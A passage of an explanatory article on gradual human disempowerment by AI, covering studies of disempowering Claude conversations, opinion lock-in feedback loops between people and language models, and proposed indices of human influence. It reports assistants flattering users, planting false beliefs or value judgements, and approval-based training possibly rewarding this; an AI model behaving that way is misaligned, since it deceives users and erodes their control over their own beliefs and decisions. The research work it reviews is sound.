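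A change in who leaves ratings could still produce the same trend. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in one month. They rate 500 of these to complain about basic mistakes, and 20 of the others have disempowerment potential. A better model then makes fewer mistakes, so the complaints fall to 100 and the total falls to 600. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rises from 2% to 3.3%, although nobody is using Claude any differently.

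On all three dimensions, users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Their ratings fell below average when they seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own. People who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

If companies trained their assistants to win immediate approval, such ratings could make the assistants more like the flattering AI in Davidson's scenario. The researchers found only limited evidence that training already has this effect. They tested a preference model, which scores an AI's answers during training, on 360 prompts they had designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make such replies much more or less common. The users' ratings are also hard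 to interpret, because they apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker reply.

### Individuals and institutions

Sharma and colleagues do not present their results as a measurement of gradual disempowerment, which they call more permanent, structural and pervasive than the kind they studied. They think gradual disempowerment could happen with or without that kind.

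Dispatchers who lose their jobs to a haulage firm's software may never have used a chatbot. They lose their wages and much of their influence, but they are not disempowered in the study's sense, because they know exactly what has happened to them and what they value. A man who lets Claude write every message to his girlfriend is disempowered in that sense, but his employer and his government need him as much as before. The rate of severe conversations could therefore rise, or fall to zero, whether or not companies and states still need people.

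Lost skills are another example of the difference. Sharma and colleagues don't count forgetting how to navigate by the stars as disempowering if one has GPS, because it needn't affect anyone's beliefs or values. But navigators lose their bargaining power when nobody needs them any more.

The study suggests one way the two problems might connect. Before people have to compete with AI that works alone, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. If those people win because they are faster, but their work reflects the AI's judgement more than their own, important work could drift away from human values while people still had their jobs. For example, a minister's office that let a model draft its policies might produce more of them than a careful rival, even though nobody there had decided what the policies were for. The Claude data can't be used to test this, because they consist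 of separate consumer conversations and don't follow a person or an organisation over time. Researchers would have to compare the decisions of similar offices with and without AI.

### Feedback between people and language models

Tianyi Alex Qiu, who spoke at the Vancouver workshop, has studied a process that is closer to the cultural part of the theory because it involves whole populations. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models learn opinions from people, repeat them back and so make those opinions harder to change.

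In one mathematical model, many people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. People keep gathering their own evidence. The AI learns from their opinions and tells everyone its conclusion. People treat this conclusion as independent evidence, though it is based partly on what they told the AI, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their new, more confident opinions.

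The outcome depends on how much the people and the AI trust one another. Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, *λ*₁ the weight the AI gives each person's opinion, and *λ*₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. Each trip round the loop between the people and the AI multiplies the weight of an old opinion by (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂. If this product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, old opinions gain weight faster than new evidence can correct them, and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 people and equal weights, this happens once the weights exceed 0.1.

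That threshold is low, but the people in the model never talk to one another, check facts or notice that the AI is repeating them. Qiu and his co-authors acknowledge that fact-checking and other sources of knowledge could weaken the loop. People may also give an opinion less weight when it comes from a large crowd.

They next simulated 100 people with a small GPT model. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an AI authority about four controversial questions, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. They took the authority for an expert, but it got its beliefs from them. Opinion converged near one extreme on all four questions. On one, the group began split into two camps and was almost unanimous after 200 rounds. The researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the result shows how such a feedback loop could work but not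 that real people behave this way.

To study real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They used software to extract the concepts in the conversations and arrange them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They scored the diversity of users' messages from 0 (all concepts identical) to 1 (no concepts related). Their main test covered only the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

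The results were mixed. Over the year, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the loop exists, diversity should also start to fall faster after the website switches to a newer version of a model, trained on more recent human data. The researchers could study three such switches. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after all three, though other measures gave a less consistent result for one of them. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

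Three switches are very few, and a new version may differ from the old one in many ways besides its training data. The researchers weren't certain why diversity dropped. Their score also measures what people write about more than what they believe. Two users who argue for and against abortion count as discussing the same concept, and someone who asks about taxes and then about prayer adds diversity without holding any unusual opinion. So there is some early evidence that new models narrow what people discuss with them, but much weaker evidence that they entrench people's beliefs.

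The effect may depend on what people use AI for. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote metaphors either alone or with AI. The metaphors became less varied as a group when AI supplied the ideas, but stayed about as varied as before when it only refined what people had written. The researchers had fixed their main analysis in advance.

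*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models a similar problem in which many writers use the same AI. Each writer may become easier to understand while the group's language becomes less varied. But less variety doesn't necessarily mean that people have less influence. Schools and television made many national languages more uniform, and people still ran both.

### Attempts at an index

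Several papers from 2026 try to define human influence precisely enough to measure it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong and effective human influence. It defines influence as people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. A low score would mean permanent disempowerment only if people had also lost every realistic means of recovering their influence. France, for example, would have scored very low under occupation in 1943 and much higher two years later. The scale also does not specify whose influence counts, so a country run by a few people for their own benefit might be hard to score.

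*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets out what a good index for one person would need. It should not depend on assumptions about which goals people are likely to have, and its highest and lowest values should mean something. It should also show how much control a person has lost, and measure control rather than luck. Income fails the last requirement, because someone who receives a generous payment whatever she does is well off but isn't controlling anything. A comfortable citizen under relative disempowerment is in roughly the same position.

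*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines power as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals, and combines individual scores into a group total. It does not cover people's ability to affect what others can achieve. This is a serious omission for measuring institutions, because voters, strikers and officials have influence mainly through what they can make possible or impossible for others.

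*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models governments whose capacity declines by 8% a year, with a separate rate of 9% for losses through disuse. At 8% a year, capacity would halve in slightly over eight years. The paper also tests rates from 3% to 15%, at which halving would take from 23 years down to about four. The rates come from older research on subjects such as outsourcing and institutional memory, not from governments that had handed work to AI. Some of that research fits the model poorly. One cited study found that people who relied on AI lost 10 to 15% of a skill each month, which would exceed 70% in a year if it continued.

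None of these papers follows a real institution from year to year. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends such long-term studies for armed forces, because people may not notice small losses of control until they have already given up their authority. It adds that researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone. Even without an agreed definition, an army could record how long officers spend on each strike that an AI system recommends, how often they reject its recommendations, and whether they could still plan the operation without it.
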